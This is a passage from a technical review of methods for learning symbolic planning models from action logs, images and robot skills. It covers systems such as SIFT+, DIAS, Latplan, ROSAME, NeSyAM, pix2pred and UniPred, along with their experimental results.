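SIFT's logs list more objects than an ordinary log would, because a STRIPS action can affect only the objects it names. In the sliding-tile puzzle, a player shifts numbered tiles on a board with one empty cell. A STRIPS log lists the tile, the cell it leaves and the cell it enters, but the player only presses "right". Deciding which objects to list is already part of the modelling. In their 2026 paper, Gösgens and colleagues raise this objection to their own earlier work, writing that such traces "often presume knowledge of the hidden domain that is to be learned".

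SYNTH, the algorithm from *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, drops the superfluous arguments, but in return it needs to see the states. The hidden model is now in STRIPS+, so the preconditions determine the missing arguments, and SYNTH looks for descriptions that single them out. Suppose the log contains the bare action up(), which moves the gap up by one cell. SYNTH finds three hidden arguments in turn:

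- z₁ is the cell with no tile in it;
- z₂ is the cell above z₁;
- z₃ is the tile in z₂.

SYNTH builds each description one condition at a time. If no object fits the description in some state where the action occurred, the last condition was wrong and SYNTH drops it. If several objects fit, it adds another condition. If exactly one object fits in every such state, SYNTH has found a hidden argument. Once it has found all the hidden arguments, the remaining problem is to learn rules from complete states and actions, as in the previous section.

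The logs in SYNTH's tests contained half of the usual arguments on average, and none in the sliding-tile puzzle. The learned models agreed with the hidden ones in every check on 14 domains, and learning took between 0.8 seconds and 28 minutes. Here too, the team chose traces and problems large enough for learning to succeed. Size matters because a wrong description can look right on a small problem. For example, in a version of the puzzle with separate x and y coordinates, the learned model kept invalid descriptions when the boards were smaller than 5 by 5.

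In their May 2026 paper, Gösgens and colleagues relax both requirements. Suppose the log contains move(c'), pick(o) and drop(), so it records where the robot went but not where it came from. SIFT's feature for at(c) needs both cells, so it no longer works. The new algorithm, SIFT+, therefore also tries *mutex features*, which represent predicates that can hold for only one value at a time. In the mutex feature for at(c), move(c') makes at(c') true and makes whichever at fact was previously true false. The feature passes the test if every fact gets a single truth value at each point in the traces and the robot is never in two cells at once.

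Once SIFT+ has learned at(c), it can track the robot's cell at every step and add it to pick and drop as a hidden argument. It learns hold(o) in the same way, which identifies the package that drop() puts down. Pick and drop now have all their arguments back, so atP(o,c) is an ordinary feature again. The algorithm alternates between learning new predicates and recovering hidden arguments until it finds no more or reaches a preset limit.

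SYNTH+ works the same way but can also use some observed predicates from the start. The paper treats three cases, which look like this for delivery with one robot:

| View of the state | Actions in the log | What the learner observes | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SIFT+) | move(c'), pick(o), drop() | only the actions | at, atP, hold |
| Some predicates in full | right(), up(), …, pick(o), drop() | the robot's cell and which cells lie left of or below which | atP, hold |
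| Some predicates only locally | right(), up(), …, pick(), drop() | the same, plus any package in the robot's own cell (at most one per cell) | hold |

"Locally" means that the learner sees only facts about objects that some currently possible action involves. In the sliding-tile puzzle with argument-free actions, the learner needs to see only where the gap is and which tiles are next to it, because no other tile can move yet. The position of the gap must always be visible because the chain of descriptions starts there and leads to the neighbouring cell and then to the tile in it.

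In all three cases, Gösgens and colleagues prove that sufficient extended traces exist. Besides well-formedness, the proofs assume that the agent can always return to its starting state and that the hidden arguments and predicates do not depend on one another circularly. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in the experiments the algorithms also learned domains where the agent cannot always return.

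Those experiments cover the first two cases. SIFT+ learned all 14 domain versions correctly from actions that named on average 55% of their usual arguments. Thirteen took at most 152 seconds each, but Driverlog, a transport domain with trucks and drivers, took 31 hours because SIFT+ had to test about 1.5 million mutex features. SYNTH+ learned its three domains in 8 to 23 minutes, and neither SIFT+ nor SYNTH could have learned them from the same data. All these runs used extended traces, so the learner had some information about which states were the same.

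The objection is therefore much weaker, but it still partly holds, because someone has to record enough to identify each action, either in its arguments or in the observed part of the state. For example, if the arguments of a robot's pick-up action do not include the package, the learner must be able to observe which package was picked up.

### Learning the rules with neural networks

Symbolic algorithms such as SIFT discard a hypothesis after one contradiction, whereas a neural network adjusts its parameters gradually and can tolerate some errors in the data. The neural approach might also be extended later to take images as input. Two recent systems train networks from which one can read STRIPS rules.

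DIAS, the system of Reiter and colleagues, learns from single steps rather than from action sequences in SIFT's sense. Each training example contains the complete symbolic states before and after the step and an action name such as "move". The predicates are known and take one or two arguments. Only the action's arguments are missing, so DIAS has to find out which objects the action involved while it learns the rule.

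A network first builds a graph from the objects, the facts about them and the changes between the two states, then uses it to assign objects to up to five argument slots. DIAS stores a probability for every possible precondition and effect over these slots, and uses these probabilities to predict the next state. Training reduces the prediction error. It also favours few effects and many preconditions, but only where this does not conflict with accurate prediction. After training, DIAS keeps every precondition and effect with a probability above one half.

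Reiter and colleagues trained DIAS ten times on each of 14 domains and compared the successor states that the learned and true models allow. With action names only, DIAS learned nine domains perfectly in every run, and 110 of the 140 runs succeeded overall. With full arguments, it learned every domain in every run except Satellite, where it failed because of actions that change nothing. In a version of Satellite modified so that every action has some effect, DIAS succeeded with full arguments but still failed without them. L1, a SAT-based system by Balyo and colleagues that works from the same kind of data, learned 6 of 13 domains perfectly from one random run each. It missed preconditions it cannot express, such as those about objects the action does not change.

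DIAS is only partly robust to noise. With an average of one randomly chosen fact flipped per step, it still learned the delivery domain and the sliding-tile puzzle perfectly in all five runs, but never did so in seven other domains. The learned rules are also hard to read. Across all 47 action schemas, the learned models contain 915 negative preconditions about changeable facts, while the original models contain 8. Most of the extra conditions are true whenever the action is possible, so they seldom affect a plan, but they remove much of the readability that makes symbolic models attractive.

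Núñez-Molina and colleagues learn from action sequences and tested whether building the structure of STRIPS into the network helps. In a transformer, components called attention heads let each position in a sequence use information from earlier positions. In their STRIPS Transformer, each head represents one fact. For every action that requires this fact, the head finds the most recent earlier action that changed it. If that action deleted the fact, the head marks the later action as impossible. For each action and fact, three numbers between 0 and 1 encode whether the action requires, changes or deletes the fact. With the right numbers, the network provably classifies every sequence correctly, and rounding the numbers gives a STRIPS model.

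The alternative was a standard transformer with one modification, *stick-breaking* attention, which favours the most recent relevant position but has no built-in representation of facts. Both networks trained on 100,000 sequences in which about half of the attempted actions were impossible and each action was labelled as possible or impossible. SIFT uses only successful actions. The table shows the percentage of planning problems in the larger version of each domain that a planner solved using the extracted models.

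| Domain | STRIPS Transformer, average of three runs | STRIPS Transformer, run with the best training accuracy | Stick-breaking transformer, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (8 blocks) | 53 | 94 | 100 |
| Ferry (8 cars) | 28 | 70 | 100 |
| Sliding tiles (8 tiles) | 63 | 92 | 100 |
| Maze (7 by 7) | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Logistics (5 cities) | 88 | 100 | 100 |

The STRIPS Transformer's built-in structure did not help. Núñez-Molina and colleagues suspect that it makes training harder, since the model can represent all these domains exactly but training often fails to find the right parameters. The model also needed more data. On the blocks domain, it did poorly with fewer than 50,000 sequences, while the stick-breaking transformer allowed perfect planning after training on 1,000. On sequences up to four times as long as those in training (twice as long for the maze), the stick-breaking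 transformer classified 96% to almost 100% correctly, compared with 24% to 58% for transformers with ordinary attention.

However, the stick-breaking transformer got its symbols from artificial actions added to the sequences. A planner needs the start and the goal in the model's own vocabulary, so these actions set the facts of the initial state and tested facts at the end of each sequence. For the stick-breaking transformer, the tests covered every fact in the hidden model, and the extracted rules use exactly those facts. It had to learn how the facts change in between, but it did not invent any. The STRIPS Transformer did invent facts, such as those labelled p80 and p99 in its rule for stacking one block on another, which correspond to nothing in the initial states or goals.

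Neither network is a direct competitor to SIFT, because their models are propositional. The version with eight blocks has 128 separate actions, and SIFT's running time grows exponentially with the number of action schemas. SIFT avoids this growth in lifted domains because four schemas cover any number of blocks. In its experiments with seven blocks, five sequences of 85 actions each were enough.

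## How are symbols learned from images?

The learners described so far read symbolic states or action names from a log, but a camera supplies neither. If a robot's record of pick(p,c2) consists of one photograph from before the action and one from after, the learner must work out both which facts each photograph shows and what picking does, and it cannot check either answer without relying on the other.

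Suppose a draft rule gives a probability of 0.8 that picking adds hold(p), but the learner's image classifier gives hold(p) a probability of only 0.2 in the photograph taken afterwards. Training will reduce this disagreement by changing the classifier or weakening the rule, but the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. Training can also make the two consistent with each other when both are wrong. In the extreme case, the classifier outputs the same facts for every photograph and the rules give no action any effect, which produces no prediction errors but is useless for planning.

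### Latplan: facts without names

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) introduced Latplan, which learns from pairs of images alone. Each pair shows a puzzle before and after one legal move. Nobody labels the images, names the moves or specifies how many kinds of move there are.

Latplan's main component is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. Ordinary autoencoders use continuous numbers such as 0.37, but a planner needs facts that are either true or false, so Latplan's code must be made of bits. Rounding the numbers after training doesn't work, because the network hasn't learned to reconstruct images from zeros and ones. Rounding them during training also fails, because training relies on measuring how slight changes in the numbers affect the error, and rounding usually erases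 slight changes.

Latplan therefore makes the code discrete gradually. For each bit, the encoder computes a number l, and the value in the code is

z = sigmoid((l + noise) / τ),

where the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is a "temperature" that falls during training. Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, the long account of the later versions, lower τ from 5 to 0.5. Leaving out the noise, l = 2 gives z = 0.60 at the start and 0.98 at the end. After training, a simple threshold replaces the formula, and the bit is true if l is positive.

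A code can be good enough to reconstruct images and still be bad for planning. The network usually has more bits than it needs, and for a spare bit, l may stay close to zero, so that a little noise in the image flips the bit. The reconstruction doesn't suffer because the decoder learns to ignore that bit, but a planner treats the two resulting codes as different states. For example, two photographs of the same position might produce the codes 1010 and 1011. If the goal image has the code 1011 but every learned action that leads to this position produces 1010, the planner will report that the problem has no solution. Even when the planner does find a solution, it may waste time exploring the same position under several codes.

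Asai and colleagues call this the symbol stability problem. Standard training pulls each unneeded bit towards a 50% chance of being true, which is as random as a bit can be. They changed this default to 10%. If q is the probability that the bit is true, the training penalty becomes, up to a constant,

−H(q) + q log 9,

where H(q) is the entropy, a measure of randomness. The second term makes it costly for a bit to be true, so bits tend to be true only when the reconstruction needs them. With this change, noise flipped fewer bits, and the planner wrongly declared fewer problems unsolvable. The overall gain was modest, though. With the most successful planner setting, the number of valid plans rose from 248 to 256 out of 280.

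The simplest version of Latplan turns every observed pair of images into a separate action. If the code changes from 0011 to 0101, the action applies only when the code is 0011, and it changes the second bit to 1 and the third to 0. This model contains only moves that appear in the data. Later versions group moves that change the bits in the same way, and they train the code and the action rules together, so the code adapts until the moves fit the STRIPS format. The latest version also learns preconditions by treating them as the effects of the same action run backwards.

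Asai and colleagues tested Latplan on an 8-puzzle with handwritten digits, a 15-puzzle cut from a photograph, two versions of the Lights Out puzzle, a blocks domain and Sokoban. The planner found plans for 270 of the 280 problems. Programs that inspected the image sequences judged 256 of these plans valid, so the other 14 were correct in the model but wrong in the puzzle. The team trained 30 configurations for each puzzle and reported the one with the most valid plans, so these figures are closer to a best case than to what a new user should expect. Latplan did poorly on a version of the Tower of Hanoi with only 256 states. One suspected reason is that the smallest disk rarely appears near the top of the image, so the autoencoder sees few examples of it there.

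The learned models are neither lifted nor readable. A person can write the 8-puzzle with four schemas, one for each direction. Latplan's model has 1,665 actions without parameters, with an average of about 59 preconditions each, such as "not z16". The decoder can turn every step of a plan into a picture, so people can inspect the plan, but they can't tell whether "not z16" belongs in a rule. Adding one block to the blocks domain requires retraining from scratch. The goal must also be a complete image, so a user can't ask for just the first three tiles to be in place.

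### Giving the learner the predicates

In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Lifted Action Models from Visual Traces*, Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2024) get lifted, readable rules by giving the learner more information. A person names the predicates and actions and specifies the types of their arguments. Each trace contains the images, the actions performed and a symbolic description of the final state. Their system, ROSAME, learns the action rules while learning to recognise whether a predicate such as hold(p) is true in an image.

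The description of the final state ties the symbols to their intended meanings. If a trace ends with drop(p,c3) and the description contains atP(p,c3) and free but not hold(p), the learner has evidence about what drop does, which constrains what the previous image can show. Xi and colleagues leave out the image of the final state because an image with a complete description would be an ordinary labelled example for the classifier.

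For each action and predicate, ROSAME learns the probabilities of four roles. In the delivery domain, the correct roles for pick(o,c) are:

| Role | Predicates |
|---|---|
| Added | hold(o) |
| Required, and still true afterwards | at(c) |
| Required and deleted | atP(o,c), free |
| Not involved | hold(o) and the others have roles, so only irrelevant predicates such as lit(c) |

If p is the probability that a fact is true before the action, its predicted probability afterwards is

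p′ = p(1 − del) + (1 − p) · add,

where del and add are the probabilities that the action deletes or adds the fact. Training penalises any difference between p′ and the classifier's reading of the next image. It also penalises preconditions that the classifier considers false. Because these calculations are all smooth, the same training run can adjust both the classifier and the rules. The learned models closely resembled human-written ones and were sometimes better, according to Xi and colleagues.

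### Correcting the guesses with an integer program

*Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, April 2026) removed the need for action labels. The learner receives symbolic descriptions of the first and last states, and only images of the states in between. An additional network predicts which action took place between each pair of consecutive states.

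This makes mistakes harder to correct. In the blocks domain, picking a block up from the table and unstacking it from another block both leave it in the gripper. If the network labels some unstacking steps as "pickup", the pickup rule can no longer require the block to be on the table. The weakened rule fits the mislabelled steps better, which makes the wrong label look more plausible. Xi and colleagues found that training often got stuck in such self-reinforcing errors.

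They use a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, to break the cycle. The variables here are yes-or-no decisions about which facts hold at each step, which action occurs and what each schema contains. A solution must have exactly one action at each step, match the given first and last states, and contain schemas consistent with the whole trace.

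Among the solutions that meet these conditions, the solver searches for the one closest to the networks' predictions. A fact with predicted probability P adds 2P − 1 to the score if the program makes the fact true, and 0 if the program makes it false. Suppose the classifier gives hold(p) a probability of 0.9 and free a probability of 0.55, but the rules do not allow both. Making hold(p) false would lower the score by 0.8, whereas making free false would lower it by only 0.1, so the solver favors making free false.

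The networks first train alone for 50 rounds. In every later round, the solver corrects three or four randomly chosen traces, and its solution provides provisional labels for further training. These labels lose 1% of their weight per round because early solutions rest on poor predictions and may be wrong. The solver handles only a few traces at a time because its running time grows rapidly with their number and length.

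Xi and colleagues generated 2,000 traces per domain and trained on 90% of them. The table shows results for the longest traces they tried, without and with the program. "Model errors" counts the differences between the learned schemas and the true ones.

| Domain | Steps per trace | Model errors | Facts recognised (%) | Actions recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, drawn with handwritten digits | 3 | 10 → 0 | 89 → 98 | 14 → 85 |
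| Blocks, computer-drawn | 3 | 4 → 0 | 94 → 99 | 67 → 89 |
| Gripper | 9 | 6 → 0 | 86 → 100 | 8 → 100 |
| Logistics | 9 | 0 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 5 | 0 → 0 | 97 → 99 | 58 → 81 |
| 8-puzzle | 5 | 0 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 97 → 93 |

In three of the six cases, the system learned a correct model only with the program. In the other three, the networks learned the correct rules without it, and on the 8-puzzle the program made action recognition slightly worse. Scores for recognising facts can also mislead. In the Gripper row, the classifier without the program got 86% of the facts right, although the system recognised hardly any actions. Only seven to nine of the 28 facts in this domain are true at any moment, so a classifier that labelled every fact false would score about 70%.

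The evaluation behind "zero errors" also allows actions with the same types of arguments to swap names, because nothing in the data connects a name to a movement. In one of the published blocks models, the pickup action requires the robot to be holding the block and puts it on the table, while putdown picks it up. The model has the right structure, but someone has to match the names to the movements before a robot executes its plans. Otherwise, the robot would do the opposite of what the plan requires.

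Missing action labels make learning difficult even without recognition errors. Reiter and colleagues, whose system DIAS learns from complete symbolic states, point out that finding the actions' arguments from their names alone is in general as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure.

### When the image does not show everything

Both systems by Xi and colleagues assume that every image fully determines the state. If something blocks the camera's view of the gripper, ROSAME's classifier still produces a probability for hold(p), and training treats this guess as evidence about what pick does.

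NeSyAM, presented by Kikaj and colleagues in September 2026, applies its classifier only to the first image. It draws a possible initial state from the classifier's probabilities, then simulates the recorded actions in order using its current rules. Another network measures how well each simulated state fits the corresponding image, and the last state has to match the symbolic description. Training makes well-fitting simulations more likely. If an image doesn't show the gripper, the rules still carry hold(p) forward from the previous step.

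The simulation follows the logic of STRIPS more strictly than ROSAME does. Let p_N, p_P, p_A and p_D be the probabilities that a predicate is not involved, required and kept, added, or required and deleted. If a fact is false before the action, the action cannot have required it, so only two roles remain possible. The fact then becomes true with probability

p_A / (p_A + p_N).

For example, if p_A is 0.6, p_N is 0.2, and p_P and p_D are 0.1 each, this probability is 0.75, whereas ROSAME's formula gives 0.6. If the fact was true beforehand, NeSyAM rules out "added" instead, and the fact stays true with probability (p_N + p_P) / (p_N + p_P + p_D).

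Kikaj and colleagues use variational inference to explain how the two systems are related. Exact learning would have to sum over every possible sequence of hidden states. With five blocks there are 36 facts, so each moment alone has 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, combinations. Variational inference replaces the sum with a simpler distribution q over state sequences S and maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence:

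E_q[log p(later images, final state | S)] − KL(q ‖ p(S | first image, actions)).

The first term measures how well the sequences fit the evidence. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from the rules' predictions. NeSyAM uses those predictions as q, so the second term is zero. ROSAME roughly corresponds to using a q that reads each image separately and leaving the fit to the images out of the bound. Its rules therefore have to match every reading, even when the image shows nothing useful. This explains the difference well, but the experiments do not test the bound as a training method, because NeSyAM instead maximised a sampled approximation of the likelihood.

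The experiments covered the same six visual domains with complete images, images covered in random places, and images covered where the action took place. The first image and the final description were always complete. The domains have 191 possible pairs of an action and a predicate in total. The predicate has a role in the action in 90 of these pairs and no role in the other 101. The table shows how many pairs of each kind the systems classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

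| Images | Real roles, NeSyAM | Real roles, ROSAME | Unrelated pairs, NeSyAM | Unrelated pairs, ROSAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.0 | 87.0 | 28.3 | 96.3 |
| Randomly covered | 88.3 | 61.3 | 36.3 | 46.3 |
| Covered at the action | 89.3 | 68.0 | 24.3 | 59.0 |

NeSyAM found nearly all the real roles even when parts of the images were covered, while ROSAME missed many. ROSAME did somewhat better when the covers were placed where the action happened than when they were placed at random, perhaps because their position reveals which objects the action involved. With complete images, NeSyAM still found all 18 real roles in the blocks domain as the number of blocks rose from five to eight, while ROSAME's count fell from 18 to about 8.

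However, NeSyAM also gave most of the unrelated predicates a role, in about 73 of the 101 pairs even with complete images. Kikaj and colleagues attribute this to the familiar ambiguity about facts that are true before and after every occurrence of an action.

That explanation is incomplete. In the blocks domain, six of the eight unrelated pairs concern facts that are always false when the action occurs. For instance, a block about to be stacked is in the robot's gripper, so it is never on the table. NeSyAM classified only about one of the eight pairs correctly, probably because its transition formula contains only p_A and p_N when a fact is false beforehand, so the data give no reason to lower p_P or p_D. ROSAME penalises preconditions that are false, and it classified all eight correctly. If a model wrongly lists an always-false fact as a precondition, a planner can never use that action.

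### What people still supply

| System | Predicates and objects | Actions | States described in symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latplan | none | none, but each pair of images must show one move | none |
| ROSAME | predicate names, argument types, list of objects | every action with its arguments | last |
| ROSAME with the integer program | the same | names and argument types, but not which action occurred | first and last |
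| NeSyAM | the same | every action with its arguments | last |

Only Latplan creates its own facts, and people can't read them. The other systems depend on a person to choose predicates that are sufficient for planning, although some robot systems now use vision-language models to propose them. A system with lifted rules can still be limited to a fixed set of objects. ROSAME's rules still apply when someone adds a sixth block, but its classifier produces one number for each fact about the original objects, so it has no output for facts about the new block.

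The tests avoid much of the difficulty of real images. In the data that Xi and colleagues used, handwriting varies between traces and blocks can stand in different places on the table, but the images are still grids of digits or computer drawings. Each image shows exactly one state between two completed actions, so no system had to decide where in a continuous video one action ends and the next begins. Every recorded action succeeded. Latplan was tested on images with added noise, but Asai and colleagues expect it to fail on digits that are rotated or written in an unfamiliar style.

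## How do robots learn symbols that match their skills?

In the image-based systems of the last section, either a person chose the predicates or a network invented bits that nobody could read. A robot's symbols can instead come from its skills, such as driving to a place or grasping an object, which engineers have usually programmed or trained beforehand. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) showed that these skills determine which facts a planner needs.

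One of their examples is a robot that must fetch a key and open a lock. The task may take place on a small grid, on a much larger grid, or in a real room that the robot perceives through its sensors. If the robot has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it, the same four facts are enough in all three cases: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open.

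### Where a skill can start and where it ends

A low-level state is a full list of measurements, such as positions and joint angles. The *precondition set* I(o) of a skill o contains every low-level state from which the robot can carry out o. The *image* of a set of states X under o contains every state in which the robot might end up if it starts somewhere in X:

Im(X, o) = {s′ : P(s′ | s, o) > 0 for some s in X}.

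In this theory, a symbol is a name for a set of low-level states, together with a test for whether the current state is in that set.

Suppose the delivery robot drives along a wall, and package p lies two metres from the corner. The skill "drive" works from anywhere along the wall and stops between 1.9 and 2.1 metres from the corner. The skill "grasp" works from anywhere between 1.8 and 2.2 metres from the corner. The image of "drive" lies inside the precondition set of "grasp", so the robot can always carry out "drive" and then "grasp". With worn wheels, "drive" might stop anywhere between 1.7 and 2.1 metres from the corner. The two sets still overlap, so the plan may often work, but the robot can no longer rely on it because it might stop closer than 1.8 metres.

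For a longer plan o₁, …, oₙ, let Z₀ be the set of possible starting states and Zᵢ = Im(Zᵢ₋₁, oᵢ) the set of possible states after step i. The plan is *feasible* if and only if

Zᵢ₋₁ ⊆ I(oᵢ) for every i from 1 to n.

Konidaris and colleagues include the goal by treating it as a final skill that can start only in a goal state.

This condition involves only the starting set, precondition sets and images, so symbols that can express those sets are sufficient to evaluate any plan. The argument that they are also necessary depends on the words "if and only if". A vocabulary that cannot express whether Z₁ lies inside I(grasp) will give the wrong answer for some plan, so every correct test has to draw the same distinctions. *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, concludes that this eliminates the problem of designing symbols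 in advance. In the example, the fact a person would call at(c2) should be true between 1.8 and 2.2 metres, regardless of where the edges of the floor tiles are, and a robot with a longer arm would need a different symbol.

The necessity claim is a little weaker than it sounds, because a vocabulary only has to be precise enough to evaluate plans correctly. For example, "drive" may stop at 1.9 metres when the robot comes from one side and at 2.1 metres when it comes from the other. Its exact image therefore depends on the starting point, but the difference doesn't matter if it affects no skill. Konidaris and colleagues allow a model to ignore such differences as long as this never changes whether a plan counts as feasible.

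### From sets of states to action schemas

The image of a skill is the set of states the robot could end up in after running it from a given set of starting states. Images can be arbitrarily hard to compute, but they are easy when a skill always leads to the same set of end states, wherever it starts. The robot can then check once, for every pair of skills, whether the end states of one lie inside the precondition set of the other. The results form a graph, and the robot plans by searching for a path through it.

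That is a reasonable description of driving, but grasping a package does not move the other packages in the room. For skills that change only some of the measurements, the image is

Im(X, o) = Effect(o) ∩ Project(X, mask(o)),

where Effect(o) is the set of all possible end states, mask(o) lists the measurements that o changes, and Project drops whatever X specified about them. This is the familiar structure of a STRIPS action. The projection deletes the old facts about the gripper and the package, the effect set adds the new ones, and everything else stays the same. Konidaris and colleagues give an algorithm that turns such skills into a PDDL model, although in the worst case the model is exponentially larger than the list of skills.

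They demonstrated the construction on a simulated playroom with 33 continuous measurements and 20 skills, where an ordinary planner needed only a few milliseconds to find a plan. They built that model by hand. In two other demonstrations, an agent learned its own model of a computer game, and a mobile robot learned one of a room with a cupboard from point clouds, map positions and joint angles. One of the robot's symbols meant that the cupboard door was open, which had to be true before the robot could fetch a bottle from inside. When skills sometimes fail, the theory replaces sets with probability distributions, and the model estimates a plan's chance of success.

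The proofs assume that the robot knows the precondition and effect sets. In practice it has to estimate them by trying its skills, so the symbols are only as accurate as the learned tests that define them. The models are also propositional. *Learning Portable Representations* calls the lack of generality a major shortcoming of the approach, because the symbols are tied to the task in which the robot learned them.

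### Plans first, motions second

A schema such as pick(p,c2) leaves out the gripper's angle and the exact point where it should close. Many robot systems fill in these details by *bilevel planning*, which *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes as alternating between two levels. A symbolic planner first produces a skeleton, a sequence of skills and objects without any numbers. For each skill, a *sampler* then draws the numbers from a learned probability distribution over values such as grasp angles, given the current positions of the objects. If the skill does not bring about the predicted facts, the system can sample again or get another skeleton from the planner.

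Suppose the robot must put packages p and q into a box, and the skeleton is to place q and then p. If the sampler puts q in the middle, there may be no room for p, but another sample may put q in a corner, leaving room for p. If the box is too small for both, no sample will work and the planner has to propose something else, such as using a second box.

The symbolic model can therefore be wrong about geometry and still be useful, if it usually leads to a workable plan after a short search. This standard is looser than certain feasibility, and it suggests a different way to choose predicates. In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2023), Silver, Chitnis and colleagues generated many candidate predicates from a simple grammar, such as "the gripper's opening is at most 0.5", and searched for a small set that makes planning easy. The search starts with no invented predicates. In each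 round it tries adding each candidate, learns action schemas from the demonstrations with each enlarged set, and keeps the candidate that most improves a planning score. The score depends on whether a planner using these schemas can reproduce the demonstrated plans, and on how many states it explores in doing so. The search stops when no addition improves the score enough.

Scoring predicates by planning avoids the degenerate solution in which a classifier outputs the same facts for every picture. The main limitation of the 2023 method is that it needs exact numerical descriptions of all objects, and a grammar over positions and angles cannot easily express that a burger patty is cooked.

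### Candidates from a vision-language model

*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the search but gets many of the candidates from a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. The system, pix2pred, gives the model the pictures from each demonstration and the names of the skills and objects. The model proposes facts that might matter, such as cooked(patty1), and adds synonyms and opposites to make the pool as varied as possible. Replacing the objects with variables turns the facts into predicates. The same model then acts as the classifier, labeling every candidate as true, false or unknown in every picture.

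In most domains this produced more than 100 candidates, many of them redundant or unreliably labelled. For burgers with several ingredients, the search kept three: whether a patty is cooked, whether lettuce is chopped, and whether the robot's hand is free. Because labels can be wrong, pix2pred does not require a precondition to be true in every example, only in 80% of them in the simulated domains.

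Without the search, schemas learned from the whole pool failed on every test, and letting the vision-language model choose the predicates worked less well than the search. Athalye and colleagues compared pix2pred with ViLa, which asks a vision-language model for the plan directly. In simulation, pix2pred learned from 3 to 12 demonstrations and beat all the earlier methods on four of five sets of tasks. In the fifth, which needed only two actions, ViLa did about as well when it also saw the demonstrations. The burger tests required up to 30 actions, and in about half of them the robot started with something in its hand, which never happened in the demonstrations. ViLa failed to put the object down first, while pix2pred's planner did so because a precondition required the hand to be free.

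For two real tasks, Athalye and colleagues photographed a person's demonstrations and then used the learned models on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Cleanup, in which the robot clears and wipes a table, had 6 demonstrations. Juice, in which it operates a juicer, had 10. The results table shows how many of three trials produced a correct plan. ViLa received the same demonstrations.

| What was new | Cleanup, pix2pred | Cleanup, ViLa | Juice, pix2pred | Juice, ViLa |
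|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different objects | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A different room | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| More objects | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| First new goal | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second new goal | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

For the second new goal in Cleanup, the eraser started inside a narrow bin. The robot had to tip out the bin, wipe the table and put the eraser back, a combination that no demonstration contained. With three trials per cell, a difference in any one cell means little, but the difference in total correct plans, 25 out of 30 for pix2pred against 16 for ViLa, is less likely to be due to luck.

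All of pix2pred's failures on the real tasks came from wrong labels at test time, not from the learned schemas. To make labelling easier, the team had marked and labelled two areas on the table, because the vision-language model could not detect whether a cup stood under the right valve of the juicer. They had also supplied the predicates for holding something and for an empty hand, because none of Spot's cameras has a reliable view of its hand. People provided the skills, the predicates needed to state the goals, and a description that distinguished each object from the rest.

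### Learning to recognise the proposed facts

Wang and colleagues addressed the labelling problem with UniPred, which uses a language model for proposals but trains its own classifiers. For each candidate predicate, the language model predicts only which skills make it true, make it false or leave it unchanged. UniPred then trains a small network as a classifier to match these predictions, without anyone labelling images. The classifier's output must switch from false to true when the robot uses a skill of the first kind, from true to false for the second, and stay constant otherwise.

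A wrong guess can lead to the same contradiction that makes SIFT reject a candidate. For example, it may imply that picking up a toy makes a fact true twice in a row, without the fact becoming false in between. No classifier can fit this contradiction, so the training error stays high. UniPred reports the error to the language model, which can then propose that putting the toy down makes the fact false.

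UniPred also handles conditions that involve all objects of a kind. The robot may wipe the table only when no toys are left on it, but "no toys on the table" is not a regular effect of any skill, because putting a toy away makes it true only if that toy was the last. UniPred computes such facts after each planned step from the simpler facts about individual toys, rather than listing them as effects. Without something like this, a learner may need a separate rule for each number of objects. Pix2pred's published model of a coffee-making task, for instance, has one rule for picking up the jug when one cup is on the table and another for when there are two.

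UniPred solved 82% to 100% of the test problems in five simulated domains, using 50 to 500 demonstrations per run. The test problems usually had more objects than the demonstrations. A network that imitated the demonstrations solved 92% of familiar satellite problems but only 12% of larger ones. IVNTR, an earlier method that finds the effects by search without a language model, matched or came close to UniPred in the three domains it could represent, but took three to four times as long to learn.

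Wang and colleagues also used photographs of two real tabletop tasks, with 20 demonstrations each. The table shows the percentage of correct plans on five new scenes per task. All the vision-language models in the comparison were GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Method | Cleaning a table | Retrieving objects from clutter |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92 | 98 |
| IVNTR with UniPred's handling of "no toys" conditions | 90 | 96 |
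| pix2pred, given the right predicates and some correct labels | 73 | 87 |
| pix2pred, given the right predicates | 33 | 18 |
| ViLa with hand-written constraints | 11 | 30 |
| ViLa with demonstrations | 0 | 13 |

Without such help, pix2pred could not learn a usable model here. It missed key predicates, such as whether the hand is empty, and its labels were inconsistent in the cluttered scenes. Wang and colleagues present this as a comparison of complete systems. That description is fair because UniPred had classifiers trained on these objects. A newer vision-language model might label the scenes better.

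IVNTR (second row of the table) is nearly as accurate as UniPred without any proposals from a language model. This suggests that the accuracy comes mainly from the trained classifiers and the selection of predicates, while the language model saves time. Across four simulated domains, schemas based on a single answer from the language model alone solved 25% of the test problems, compared with 94% for the full method.

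On a real robot arm, UniPred scored 0.78 on table cleaning and 0.87 on retrieval. A score of 1 means success on the first attempt every time, and later successes earn partial credit. A person choosing each skill in turn for the same robot scored 0.87 and 0.95. Most of UniPred's failures came from classifier errors in situations unlike those in the demonstrations.

### Processes that run without the robot

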